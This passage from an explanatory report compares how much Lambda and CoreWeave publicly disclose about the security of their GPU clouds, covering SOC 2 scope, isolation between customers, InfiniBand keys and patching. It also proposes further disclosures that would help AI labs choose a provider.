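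The SOC 2 scope listed in the datasheet also leaves out confidentiality, which Nvidia requires. The security criteria already cover access to systems, so this omission doesn't mean Lambda neglects customers' secrets, and Lambda may have widened the scope since. Lambda says it reviews the SOC 2 reports of the data centers it uses.

CoreWeave's statements are more specific, so a lab can ask to see the attestation records or BMC rules they describe. CoreWeave has also abandoned a weak design. Patel and colleagues report that it used to put several customers in one Kubernetes cluster, separated by namespaces, with a vCluster for each, but switched to a separate cluster per customer a couple of years before their article appeared. An outsider relying on a review from before the switch would therefore be wrong about how CoreWeave separates customers.

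On this evidence, a lab could reasonably approach CoreWeave first. It couldn't conclude that Lambda is insecure, because a careful company that publishes little could have the same public record as a careless one. Much of the difference between the two companies' public records exists only because the law requires CoreWeave to publish an annual report. Nothing public shows whether either company sets its InfiniBand keys correctly, reflashes every server between customers or patches within days. The most useful check is to look at software versions, but that requires renting a machine, and CoreWeave rarely accepts short rentals.

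### What customers learn under a confidentiality agreement

Lambda's trust portal offers certificates and executive summaries of penetration tests, some only under a confidentiality agreement. The most useful document is usually the full SOC 2 report. It lists the systems the auditor examined, describes each test and notes the exceptions, which are cases where a control failed. It also shows which suppliers the auditor left out and which duties fall on the customer.

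A SOC 2 report can be public. METR, which evaluates AI models, has made its *2025 SOC 2 Type 1 Report* (2025) available to anyone. A cloud provider has more reason to be discreet, because its report may describe defenses that protect hundreds of customers. But the provider could still publish the report's scope and the exceptions it has already fixed.

A serious buyer can also interview the provider's engineers about firmware, ask for the partition settings of its own cluster, and ask about incidents too small to report to investors. Patel and colleagues advise customers to require network separation and each InfiniBand key in the main contract. A provider that leaves out a key has then broken the contract, whereas a wrong answer in an interview may have no consequences.

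### Disclosures that would help most

The most useful figure missing from public information is how long providers take to patch serious flaws. Each quarter, a provider could publish the median and longest time it took to patch every affected server after a flaw was announced. This would give attackers little help in judging how long they have to exploit a flaw, because they can already rent a machine and check its software versions, and the figures would cover only flaws that the provider had finished fixing.

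Providers could also state, for each product, whether containers, VMs or whole servers separate one customer from another. This would take one sentence, hardly help an attacker and matter most to small customers. They could also publish the date and starting point of their penetration tests.

SemiAnalysis could add to the public information faster than any provider, because it already has detailed results for 25 of them. It could publish a security score for each, separate from the tiers. Naming a provider with an unfixed security flaw would endanger its customers, but according to Nanos and colleagues every provider met the 90-day repair deadline, so this reason for withholding names mostly no longer applies.
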